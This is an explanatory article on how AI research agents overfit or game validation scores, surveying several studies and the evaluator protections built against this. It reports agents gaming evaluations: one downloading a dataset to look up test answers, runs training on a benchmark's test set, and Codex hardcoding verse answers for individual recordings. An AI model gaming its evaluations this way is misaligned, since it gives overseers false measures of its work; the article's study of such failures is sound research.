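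A user on the project's GitHub page asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The larger-model result is some evidence against this, since edits that merely suited the validation text would not have helped with the language tasks. It is weaker evidence for runs on less powerful machines, because Karpathy advises people using them to evaluate on much less text. This saves time but makes each score noisier and the set easier to overfit.

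Karpathy expects the leading AI companies to make this kind of transfer routine. In posts that Kahn quotes, Karpathy describes many agents tuning small models and the most promising ideas moving up to larger and larger models, while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges". Each step up would filter out some of the ideas that scored well by luck on the smaller models. But if thousands of ideas reach the larger models, the developers are selecting on those scores too, and will need another check that they didn't use to make the selection.

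### A fault the agent did not notice

O'Reilly published a user's account of a different kind of failure, in which the agent stopped making progress during an overnight run. The agent ran 40 experiments, kept nine, discarded 28 and lost three to crashes. Validation loss fell by 5.9% and peak memory use fell from 44 GB to 17 GB, but experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping.

The user found the cause by reading the logs. A linter, a program that checks and tidies code, was running on the rented machine. Every time the agent saved train.py, the linter changed one of the learning rates from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent checked the version history, which contained the value it had chosen, but not the file that ran. It kept proposing ideas and recording plausible results, and never reported a problem.

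The user estimates the loss at about four hours of computing. The 40 five-minute experiments contain only 3 hours and 20 minutes of training, so the estimate must include about 40 minutes of overhead. The bigger problem was probably that the scores, though accurate, belonged to a different recipe from the one in the record. Anyone who reran the winning recipe on a machine without the linter would have trained a different model. A held-out set could not have revealed this, because the trained model was as good as its score.

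The user's remedy is a three-line check before each experiment that the file has not changed. That would catch this fault, but a person first had to discover it by wondering why the numbers had gone flat. If the linter had happened to pick a better learning rate, the score would have improved and the user might never have looked.

### A larger loop with a protected evaluator

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a loop that protects the measurement much more strongly. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, a team of agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, divided up the recipe, so that one worked on the optimiser, for instance, and another on the network's design. The agents shared a record of every earlier trial. People did not step in during a search, even to repair failed trials.

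| Task | Metric | Start | Result | Trials | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: a language model under 16 MB | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 (−0.81%) | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12: a language model trained within 90 minutes | CORE, a score on language tasks (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 (+38.7%) | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96: an image classifier with at least 96% accuracy | Training time (lower is better) | 26.36 s | 25.15 s (−4.59%) | 97 | 4 |

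The agents kept 45 of the 1,197 trials. Another 592 ran properly but did not beat the best score, and the remaining 560 crashed or failed a check.

For Parameter Golf, the system used the contest's official evaluation and rejected any model that was too big or took more than ten minutes to train or to evaluate. For NanoChat-D12, a protected program read the score from the training log, and the agents' code could not download anything while it ran. For the image task, an outside script timed the training so that a recipe could not report a false time. Models also had to reach 96% accuracy, however fast they trained, and this requirement disqualified 81 of the 97 trials.

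The researchers then looked for edits that touched the evaluators and found none in the NanoChat-D12 and image searches. The Parameter Golf logs were in an older format, so they had to inspect saved copies of the code instead. They did not run the same agents without the protection, so we can't tell from this result how many exploits it prevented.

The 38.7% gain is real but very specific to the setup. An agent found that some of the model's attention layers (the parts that relate each word to earlier ones) ran slow code on the researchers' GPUs. It switched them to a faster kind, and the agents used the saved time to train on more data. The score rose to 0.1695 with the first change, to 0.2029 with more data and then to 0.2241. The last step, from 0.2241 to 0.2244, is too small to mean much without repeated runs. Karpathy recommends trying the same switch on small computers, but on his own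 GPU, the agent improved the score by making the opposite change.

On the image task, part of the speed-up came from skipping accuracy checks that the original program ran during training only for its log. The winning recipe averaged 96.008% over ten seeds, against a minimum of 96%. On the standard test set of 10,000 images, that margin is eight correct answers out of 100,000, so ten new seeds could easily put the recipe below the minimum. An earlier recipe that was almost as fast had failed with 95.956%. A search for speed would be expected to end up this close to the minimum, so developers who want a safety margin have to write it into the rule.

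The Parameter Golf result is the hardest to separate from noise. The researchers took its starting score from the public leaderboard instead of rerunning the starting recipe on their own machines, so the 0.81% improvement includes any difference between the two setups. The loop also kept any improvement, however small. Between trial 596 and the final recipe, the best score improved by 0.000041, from 1.072251 to 1.072210, although the agents were instructed to treat a run of changes below 0.0005 as a sign that an approach was exhausted. Still, the loop kept 36 edits, far more than the six or seven it would have kept by chance if all 900 had been useless.

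In the first 200 Parameter Golf trials, the agents that shared a record of earlier trials kept 16 edits, while a second team without the record kept three. The second team broke the limit on evaluation time in 61.5% of its trials, compared with 19.0% for the first, because its members could not learn from each other's failures. At most 77 of the second team's trials were valid, and noise alone would produce about four new best scores in that many trials, more than the three edits the team kept.

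Protecting the evaluator stops an agent from faking its score, but the agent can still overfit to the evaluation. All three results come from the same evaluations that guided the searches, and the researchers list faster benchmark overfitting among the risks of this kind of automation.

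## Research agents in Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website where people compete to train the model that makes the best predictions on a given dataset. It is useful for studying model selection because competitors choose among their own models without seeing the answers that decide the ranking. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into a benchmark for AI agents. An agent gets the competition's description and training data, one GPU and up to 24 hours. It then submits predictions for a test set whose answers it hasn't seen.

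Kaggle often keeps the test answers private after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues usually built a new test set from about 10% of the public training data. They then looked up where the agent's score would have placed on the original leaderboard. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, the top 10% earn a medal.

A Kaggle competition can have two leaderboards, a public one that competitors see while they work and a private one. MLE-bench uses the private one because Chan and colleagues found that entries sometimes overfit the public one, which shows that human competitors have this problem too. An agent in MLE-bench can check the format of its entry any number of times, but the check returns no score, so the agent can't keep resubmitting until it gets a lucky result.

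### Searching through programs

AIDE, the best of the three agent designs in the original study, searches a tree of programs. Each program trains a model and prints a validation score. A language model writes a few first drafts. AIDE then repeatedly picks a program, has the language model fix it if it crashed or make one change if it ran, and adds the new version to the tree as a branch. Finally, it submits the predictions of the program with the best validation score.

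AIDE, using OpenAI's o1-preview to write the programs, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. Given eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions. The second figure measures whether the agent can produce a medal-winning attempt but not whether it can identify one, since choosing which of the eight to keep would require knowing the test scores.

Agents also had trouble choosing among the programs from a single attempt. Chan and colleagues gave AIDE, now running GPT-4o, 100 hours per competition, and every hour they graded the program it currently ranked best. The medal rate rose from 8.7% at the usual 24 hours to 11.8% at 100 hours, but the number of medals sometimes fell in between. The agent still had the medal-winning programs in its tree, but it had ranked others above them that had better validation scores and worse test scores.

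Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, compared several ways of searching. They built a test environment called AIRA-dojo, in which every agent estimates a program's quality by five-fold cross-validation. The program splits the training data into five parts and trains five times, each time leaving out a different part to score itself on, and averages the five scores. The agents differed in how they used that average to decide what to work on next:

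- Greedy search, AIDE's method, always works on the program with the highest score.
- Monte Carlo tree search also gives some time to neglected branches. Starting at the root of the tree, it moves to the branch v with the highest value of roughly Q(v) + c√(ln N(u) / N(v)). Q(v) is the average score in that branch, N(v) is how often the search has visited it, and N(u) is how often it has visited the parent. A rarely visited branch gets a large bonus, and c sets the size of the bonus.
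- Evolutionary search keeps a small population of programs. It picks parents with probability proportional to their scores, changes one parent or combines two, and replaces the weakest members with the results.

The search method mattered less than the instructions given to the language model. With AIDE's original instructions, the more elaborate searches did no better than the greedy one. Better instructions raised the greedy agent's medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5% on the 22 easiest competitions, and tree search reached 47%.

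### The cost of choosing by validation score

Toledo and colleagues measured how much choosing the final entry by validation score lowered the agents' medal rates. The rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the agents had submitted the program with the highest test score from the same search. So in roughly one run in ten, an agent trained a medal-winning model but submitted one that did not win a medal.

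Using the test score to guide the whole search raised medal rates by 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search and 15 to 16.6 for the greedy agents. Using it only for the final choice of program gave the full benefit for tree search and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. The searches guided by validation scores had found good programs, but choosing among them by validation score did not reliably yield the best one.

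Toledo and colleagues called this systematic overfitting. But the 9 to 13 points are the most that a better final choice could gain, and some of the gap would exist without any overfitting. Suppose a search ends with 50 equally good programs, all slightly below the bronze threshold. Their test scores still differ a little by chance, and the luckiest may cross the threshold. Choosing by test score finds that program, but a method that doesn't use the test scores could pick it only by chance, because it is no better than the others.

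The longer runs are stronger evidence that something went wrong during the search. Validation results kept improving over 90 hours, but the tree-search agent's medal rate began to fall after about 50. The greedy agent with the improved instructions peaked at about 53% and then declined too. If the only problem were a noisy final choice among steadily improving programs, extra time should not have made the results worse.

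### AIRA2's evaluation protocol

Many of the same researchers then built an agent to test that explanation. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, changed how Meta's agent measures its candidates. Before the search starts, they divide the labelled data at random into three parts, and they keep the same division for every candidate and every run:

- The training set, 80% of the data, is the only part whose labels the agent can see.
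- The search set, 10%, supplies the scores that guide the search.
- The final-choice set, the last 10%, plays no part until the search is over, and then decides which candidate to enter.

The competition's test set stays separate from all three and serves as the held-out set.

Agents no longer report their own scores. When an agent finishes a program, a central program called the orchestrator runs the agent's program in a separate container (an isolated computing environment) and compares its predictions with the hidden labels. The agent sees only its score on the search set. The drawback is that the winning model never trains on the 20% of the data reserved for measuring it.

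Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 competitions, with three runs of each, on eight GPUs. Their main measure was the percentile rank, which they preferred to medals because it also registers progress far from a medal threshold. For an entry that places R-th among N entries it is

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

so coming 101st out of 1,001 gives a rank of 90. The version without the protocol let the agents split the data and compute their scores themselves, as in the earlier systems. Both versions used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

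| Average percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the protocol | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The differences here come from the averages in the results table of *AIRA2*. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report smaller improvements in the text, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 points at 72 hours, and do not explain the discrepancy. The protocol clearly helped according to both sets of figures.

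Each average has a standard error of about 3.5 to 4.3 points, much of it due to differences between competitions. With the protocol, the agent's average rank after 72 hours was about 8 in the worst competition and 100 in several others. Both versions ran on the same competitions, so the standard errors probably overstate the uncertainty in the comparison between them.

Without the protocol, the search stalled between 24 and 72 hours, but average performance hardly declined. The average rank fell by half a point, and the share of runs that won a medal rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues nevertheless describe performance without the protocol as peaking early and then degrading.

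Which agent is best depends on the metric. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIRA2 reached an average rank of 81.5 at 24 hours, ahead of 72.7 for CobraAgent, the strongest competitor. But CobraAgent won medals in more of its runs (78.9% against 72.2%) and used one GPU, while AIRA2 used eight.

### Noisy measurement or memorised data

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent measurement caused the earlier decline, and that the agents had not memorised the data. They compared final entries chosen by their scores on the search set with entries chosen by their scores on the untouched final-choice set. Test results kept improving under both methods, and the difference between them was marginal. If the agents had gradually adapted to the quirks of the search set, entries chosen by search-set scores should have done worse on the test set over time, and entries chosen on the final-choice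 set should have done clearly better.

This noise comes largely from the splits. When each program splits the data its own way, one can lead because it happened to score itself on easy examples. If this luck has a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 equally good programs will look about 2.5 points better than it is. With one fixed split, easy examples raise every program's score together, so, like the shared error in Hu and Tang's formula, they cannot affect which program wins.

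The timing also supports them. The protocol already gave a 16.5-point advantage after three hours, and the version without it improved slightly faster from then until the 24-hour mark. The harm from adapting to a validation set should grow gradually with the number of comparisons, so a large early gap suggests that the scores were unreliable from the beginning.

But AIRA2's result may not apply to the earlier systems. The comparison shows that agents did not overfit a search set whose labels they could not see. Agents in the earlier systems could see all the training labels, including the ones they scored themselves on, and so had far more opportunity to fit them. Hiding the labels may have prevented the memorisation that Hambardzumyan and colleagues looked for and did not find. A better test would fix the splits and move the scoring outside the agent, but leave the labels visible.

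The version without the protocol removed fixed splits, hidden labels and outside scoring all at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Only the separate set used for the final choice was tested on its own, and it added little, so the benefit must have come mainly from some mix of the other three.

Ordinary luck also doesn't explain why a longer search would produce worse models, because a larger search still finds better models when errors are normally distributed. A real decline, like the one Toledo and colleagues saw, fits better with rare but very large errors. Hambardzumyan and colleagues include such errors in their explanation, alongside lucky splits.

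The result also comes from fairly small searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent working on one experiment at a time tests only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on demanding tasks. At that rate, eight agents would test between 24 and 480 candidates in 72 hours. The researchers caution that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute. A search with tens of thousands of candidates would reuse the same 10% of the data many more times.

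### A bug that produced perfect scores

One of the large errors came from a competition to predict whether a person would prefer the first of two chatbot answers, prefer the second, or call it a tie. The metric was log loss, the same formula as the training loss in the summariser example, applied here to these three outcomes. A loss of zero means that the model gave the correct outcome a probability of 1 every time.

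An agent's program reported a loss of zero, although its model was unremarkable. The program was supposed to convert the three outcomes into the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and according to a comment in the code it did, but it had kept them as text, such as "winner_model_a". The scoring function was then set to look for numbers, so it matched none of the labels and returned 0.0 for any predictions instead of stopping with an error.

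This was an unintended evaluator exploit. The agent made an ordinary programming mistake that produced a reported loss of zero, which no later program could beat. A search that selected programs by their self-reported scores would therefore keep this one as its best until time ran out, and a greedy search would also keep trying to improve it.

More validation data or a new split would not have helped, because the function would have returned zero for those too. AIRA2's protocol avoids the bug by scoring the predictions with its own code. A person who saw the score would probably have been suspicious, since nobody predicts other people's preferences perfectly. A simple automatic test with random predictions would also have caught the bug, because they should score badly but would have scored zero.

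### Hidden labels that are public elsewhere

External scoring keeps the labels hidden from an agent only if the agent cannot find them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research. AIRA2 beat the benchmark's best listed published result on 11 of them. The researchers then read the code for all the solutions and found problems in five of the 11.

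The worst case was a task that asked questions about financial reports. The agent downloaded the original dataset from GitHub, built a table matching the test questions to their answers, and used its trained model only for questions it could not match. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. On a task about what pronouns refer to, all three runs downloaded and trained on examples that turned out to be the benchmark's own test set.

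The other three cases are less clear. For a programming task, the agent started from a model that had probably seen the benchmark's problems in earlier training. For two tasks about how sentences relate in meaning, it started from models already trained on very similar problems. Hambardzumyan and colleagues count this as an unfair advantage but not a leak. A developer who only wanted a good model might consider these starting models a sensible choice.

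The audit found no problems with the remaining six wins, which were by margins of 6% to 29%. Five came from models trained from scratch to predict molecular properties or demand for shared rides, where there was less to copy. The agent achieved these wins with standard competition techniques, such as averaging several models.

None of the five problems would have appeared as noise in the scores, which were accurate for their test sets. In the pronoun task, all three runs took the same shortcut, so new seeds would not have exposed it.

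### Eight GPUs with and without shared results

AIRA2's eight GPUs each have their own agent, and all the agents draw on one population of programs. Whenever an agent becomes free, the orchestrator gives it a program to improve or, 15% of the time, two programs to combine. In a population of N programs, it picks the one ranked r with probability proportional to

(N − r + 1)^(1/T)

where r = 1 is the best. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set T to 0.2, which means raising to the fifth power. In a population of ten, the best program is then chosen about 45% of the time and the second best about 27%. Because only the order counts, a program with an absurdly good score gets no more attention than any other leader would.

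To measure what sharing contributes, the researchers also ran eight agents that worked independently. Each agent wrote a solution from scratch, submitted it, and started over with no memory of the attempt. The researchers used the final-choice set to pick the winner from all the attempts, so this version had the same protection against bad measurement as the version with sharing.

| Average percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
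|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs, shared results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight GPUs, independent attempts | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Four GPUs, shared results | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One GPU, building on its own results | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

The independent agents started well but soon levelled off. Between 24 and 72 hours they gained 1.2 points, though they had time to roughly triple their number of attempts. Their seven extra GPUs made them faster, but after 72 hours they were only 1.7 points ahead of a single GPU that built on its own earlier programs, well within the standard errors.

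Independent attempts have the same limit as best-of-n sampling, because they all come from one distribution. An agent that starts from a good program samples from a better distribution, so its typical attempt may beat anything the independent agents are likely to write.

In a competition on predicting the magnetic interactions between atoms, one program added a second prediction task to help the model learn, and its score dropped. The next agent read the logs and saw that training had used only 15 minutes of a nine-hour limit and that the loss was still falling. It kept the second task, trained a larger model for longer, and reached a bronze-medal score. Later versions adopted a way of preparing the data from a much weaker program and reached a gold-medal score. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded the program that introduced the second task, and an agent working independently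 would never have seen it.

The number of candidates is therefore a poor measure of outer-loop pressure on its own, because what each candidate takes from earlier ones seems to matter at least as much. One GPU with a memory performed almost as well as eight without one, though it had time for far fewer attempts. With sharing, going from four GPUs to eight made no measurable difference at 24 or 72 hours.

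Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results for one, two, four and eight GPUs:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), with g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854n + 1)

Here t is the time in hours, n is the number of GPUs, and the published values match base-10 logarithms. The formula fits the data closely (R² = 0.98), but it predicts that doubling from four GPUs to eight would add about 3.6 points at 72 hours, when the measured score fell by half a point. The formula can only rise, so it cannot predict whether a much longer search would start to do harm. It does show that within 72 hours, and with a protected evaluator, the gains on held-out data shrank smoothly and did not reverse.

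Sharing should spread mistakes as efficiently as good ideas. If agents reported their own scores, a program with a false perfect score would become the most likely starting point for all eight. Independent agents would still produce candidates with genuine scores, and the false score would matter only at the final choice. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not run the independent agents without the protocol, so the size of this effect is unknown.

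## When validation gains carry over to new data and when they do not

Researchers were overusing validation data long before agents did. Feldman and colleagues point out that researchers reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet images and used the scores of earlier models to design later ones. A public test set used this way is in effect a validation set. In the worst case, such adaptive queries could lead to enormous overfitting, but two studies from 2019 found very little.

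### How reused benchmarks held up

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. They took pictures from the original sources and repeated the original labelling process. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and typically by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. To find out why, they split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

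L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S is a model's error on the old test set, and L_S′ is its error on the new one. L_D and L_D′ are the errors it would have on unlimited pictures collected the old way and the new way. The first bracket measures how far researchers had fitted their models to the old test set. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two collections, and the third is chance variation in which new pictures were sampled, which is at most about one percentage point for 10,000 pictures.

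A single model can't separate the first two brackets, but a decade of models can. If researchers had been fitting the old test set, the later models, which came out of more rounds of tuning, should have lost the most. They lost the least. On CIFAR-10, in percent,

new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

so every point gained on the old pictures was worth about 1.7 points on the new ones. On ImageNet it was worth 1.1. The ranking of the models hardly changed either. The new pictures were probably just harder: Recht and colleagues could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest pictures they had collected.

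The harder pictures could still mask a small amount of overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), mostly avoided this problem by using Kaggle competitions, where the public and private test sets usually come from one random split. They studied 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little or no overfitting to the public leaderboard. Among the best submissions, any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

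The exceptions usually had an identifiable cause. Two competitions had small test sets, one with 400 public and 100 private examples and the other with 209 of each. In a third, on decoding brain activity, the test data came from only seven people and the organisers split it by person, so a model could do well on the people in the public part but not on those in the private part.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much choosing a model by its test score inflates the reported result. In each run they trained 30 recipes and picked a winner twice, once by validation score and once by test score, for a total of 36,000 trained models across five benchmarks. Choosing by test score did inflate the result, but for 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main analysis, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary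 variation between runs. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs there was no inflation, almost always because the same recipe won both times. Training directly on the test examples had a much larger effect, with models memorising them almost completely and reaching 98.9% to 100% accuracy on them.

The similarity of competing models and the large number of possible labels both help explain these results. Arora and Zhang proposed another reason in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which asks how much information it would take to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. A researcher may have seen hundreds of scores, but if the final recipe is a short list of familiar choices, it can contain little information about the quirks of particular test examples.

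### Rebuilding the winner from a short prompt

A researcher can't forget the scores she has seen, but a fresh copy of an agent starts without them. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this to test the idea on eight datasets, among them census records, sentences to classify by sentiment, three sets of pictures and a large body of text. Each experiment used three agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus:

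- The explorer searches for a good model, much as in Karpathy's loop, for up to several hundred rounds. It sees only the validation score.
- The compressor reads the explorer's logs and best script, and describes the recipe in at most 64 or 32 tokens. Other agents check its draft for missing or ambiguous details.
- The reproducer gets this prompt, the training data and some starter code, and trains a model. It has no access to the validation data or the explorer's work, and its instructions forbid any tuning.

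The validation set can influence the rebuilt model only through the prompt. A 32-token prompt is too short to describe 5,000 pictures, so a recipe that wins because it suits those particular pictures should lose its advantage in the rebuilt model, while a generally good recipe should keep it.

For the sentiment task, a typical prompt named a pretrained model and gave its learning rate, weight decay and batch size. For the language model, the compressor used a shorthand that began "12L 768 6h128 rope", which gives the number of layers, their width, the attention heads and how word order is encoded. Bertran and colleagues shortened one language-model recipe further and gave each version to five reproducers. Performance held at 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, where the compressor had to leave out the batch size and two details of the network's design.

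They repeated the test each time an explorer set a new best validation score, which happened 41 times. The rebuilt model matched the explorer's in 38 cases with either 32 or 64 tokens. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. With a blank prompt, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the later matches depended on the prompts' contents.

A rebuilt model counts as a match if its score is no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. This threshold is generous. On the sentiment task, a later version of the search finished at 94.3% accuracy, so a rebuilt model would need only about 89.5% to pass, and reproducers with a blank prompt averaged 91.1%. They would also have passed on the census data. The threshold was harder to meet on the gene-expression data, where a blank prompt gave about 62% and the later search reached 75%.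 Bertran and colleagues also have simpler evidence that doesn't depend on the threshold. On all eight datasets, the explorer's held-out scores stayed close to its validation scores throughout the search.

### What a short description guarantees

Suppose someone lists every message that the compressor could possibly send, before anyone looks at the validation data. Each message leads the reproducer to one model, so there is a fixed list of possible models, however the explorer searches. For any single model h on the list, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading validation score:

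P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The chance that at least one model on the list is misleading is at most this number times the length of the list. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for ε gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

|R̂(h_m) − R(h_m)| ≤ √( ln(2|M| / δ) / 2n )

The symbols mean:

- M is the set of possible messages and |M| is how many there are.
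- h_m is the model that the reproducer builds from message m.
- R(h_m) is that model's true error rate on unlimited new data, and R̂(h_m) is its error rate on the validation set.
- n is the number of validation examples.
- δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, for instance 0.05.

The loss on each example must lie between 0 and 1, as it does when a prediction is scored as right or wrong. Apart from constants, this is the rule √(ln k / n) for a fixed batch of k recipes, with k replaced by the number of possible messages. It holds however much the explorer adapts to its scores, because the compressor can only send a message from a list fixed in advance.

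With at most B tokens from a vocabulary V, there are no more than |V|^(B+1) possible messages, so the bound becomes

√( ((B + 1) ln|V| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

For a 32-token prompt, 5,000 validation examples, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (a typical size) and δ = 0.05, the bound is √((33 × 11.5 + 3.7) / 10,000), or about 19.6 percentage points. A rebuilt model with 94% validation accuracy could therefore have a true accuracy as low as about 74.4% and still satisfy the bound. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 1.9 million validation examples.

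The bound is this loose because it counts every string of 32 tokens, including gibberish. The language-model recipe that Bertran and colleagues compressed had about 30 non-default choices. If each had been chosen from four options listed in advance, there would be 4³⁰ possible recipes, and the bound would fall to 6.7 points. Bertran and colleagues suggest giving more weight to messages to which a language model assigns high probability, but how to do this for recipes is an open question.

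The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model. A close match suggests that the explorer's recipe was simple too, but it proves nothing about the explorer's model.

### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues got a much better guarantee by restricting what the explorer learns. In this version, the explorer submits a model and receives only "improved" or "not improved", never a score.

The first model always counts as an improvement. By the j-th improvement in a search of T trials, all that the explorer has learned from the validation set is which trials produced the earlier improvements. The number of possible histories is

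N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 50 trials and seven improvements, that is C(49, 6), or about 14 million. The 32-token prompt allowed about 10¹⁶⁵ messages. The theorem then gives

ε_j = √( ln(2N_j / δ_j) / 2n )

where δ_j is the part of the accepted risk assigned to the j-th improvement. With 5,000 examples and a total risk of 0.05 split equally among seven improvements, the bound is 2.4 points for the first winner and 4.7 for the seventh. It applies to the explorer's own models, at every improvement at once, provided the researchers fix the limits on trials and improvements before they start.

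A model's score varies less when its accuracy is far from 50%, and a sharper inequality accounts for this. On the five classification datasets, which had 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples each, this inequality gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

On all eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues think this is because the useful changes are large enough that the agent only needs to know whether they helped. One-bit feedback doesn't completely rule out luck, since a candidate that scores a hundredth of a point higher is still reported as an improvement.

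The margin grows slowly as searches get longer. A search with 700 trials and 20 improvements, the scale of Karpathy's two-day run, would have a bound of 9.6 points with 5,000 examples. The worst-case error with full scores would be around 37 points, ignoring constants.

### Agents that could see the validation examples

If short prompts can't carry the details of a validation set, a recipe that depends on those details should fail to reproduce. To test this, Bertran and colleagues put the validation examples and their labels in the explorer's workspace and told it that its "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise validation accuracy. For several tasks they also made overfitting easier. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 pictures to 200, with 10% of the labels wrong.

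The agents trained on the validation examples in every task, even the three that kept their full validation sets and correct labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score in relative terms. The reproducers, now working from 128-token prompts, fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38. They also fell that far short at 6 of the other 64, which were false alarms.

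The result is clear, but it comes from an easy version of the problem. An explorer that trains on the validation set gains an advantage that a reproducer without that set can't copy, and the reproducer was also instructed to ignore any mention of validation data. Bertran and colleagues say they were not trying to model subtler kinds of overuse. The method is most useful when a developer has no spare held-out data, since scoring the checkpoints on such data would also reveal the 38 bad ones.

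Reproduction also can't detect an exploit that is easy to describe. In the AIRA2 experiments, agents trained on a benchmark's public test set, and another agent would need only a few words of prompting to do the same. The rebuilt model would match the original and pass. Bertran and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, and they banned pretrained models on ImageNet because such models may already have seen the validation data. Edge solutions would pass too, since any competent agent could follow a short instruction like "include nearly every sentence of the article".

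The reassuring results come from eight datasets, each with at least 5,000 validation examples, and from searches of at most several hundred rounds. The experiments also changed the agents' instructions and access at the same time, and no explorer that saw only scores was told to maximise the score at all costs. It is therefore unclear whether an agent given that instruction could overfit through the score alone, as the majority-vote attack does.

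### Thirty-four methods and six models

An appendix to *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much shorter search that failed completely. The paper studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One run of a full benchmark cost about $4,000, so the researchers wanted a small set of tasks that would predict an agent's score on the whole benchmark.

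Researchers asked a coding agent to find a better way to pick 32 tasks from a set of 107 and use them to predict a model's score on the full set. The agent had the results of six models on all 107 tasks. To validate each method the agent wrote, the researchers fitted it to five of the models and measured its error on the sixth, repeating this until each model had been left out once. The agent saw the average error and revised its method. The researchers also tested every method separately on a seventh model, whose results they kept hidden from the agent.

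Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The small rise means little because it comes from a single model, but reducing the validation error to almost zero did not lower the error on that model.

The search could choose 32 tasks from 107 in about 10²⁷ ways, but the validation error compared predictions with only twelve numbers, two scores for each of six models. Many selections will match twelve numbers almost exactly by luck. An error of 0.01 should have been a warning, because scores on 32 tasks can't normally predict a new model's score that accurately.

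Test results for the selection method that Aggarwal and colleagues use show how noisy such measurements are even without an agent. They tested it on nine models with the same leave-one-out procedure, and its average error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks, 2.16 with 50, and 4.21 with 51. One task more or less can't really double the error, so the 2.16 for the size they chose probably understates the method's true error. They also chose this method after comparing several on the same kind of test.

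### Memorised answers in a recitation checker

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran the same keep-or-discard loop on a problem from their app for memorising the Quran. A speech-recognition system turns a user's recitation into text, with errors. The agents wrote a text-matching program to identify which verses the user recited and divide the text between them, or to reject the recording if it isn't a recitation. The agents did not train a model, but the selection step is the same.

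The score adds the errors in detecting verses, dividing the text and rejecting other recordings. Lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) each made three attempts, with up to 30 experiments or one hour per attempt.

The first study had no held-out set. All 258 recordings counted towards the score, and the scoring program printed the correct verse numbers after each mistake. Codex reached an average score of 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude. Both had invented much the same algorithm, and Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 experiments, when the Claude runs had stopped. Codex then continued and added answers to individual recordings. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program recognised a single garbled transcript and returned its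 verse.

For the second study, the researchers made four changes at once. They held out 107 recordings and left 151 for the agents, stopped printing the correct answers, told both agents about the held-out set, and isolated the runs from one another. They also fixed three hypotheses beforehand:

- Codex would have a much larger gap between its scores on the agents' recordings and on the held-out ones.
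- Claude and Codex would be closer together on held-out recordings than in the first study, or change places.
- Both would still be far better than the empty program.

| Run | Score during the search | Held-out score | Held-out score without rejection errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
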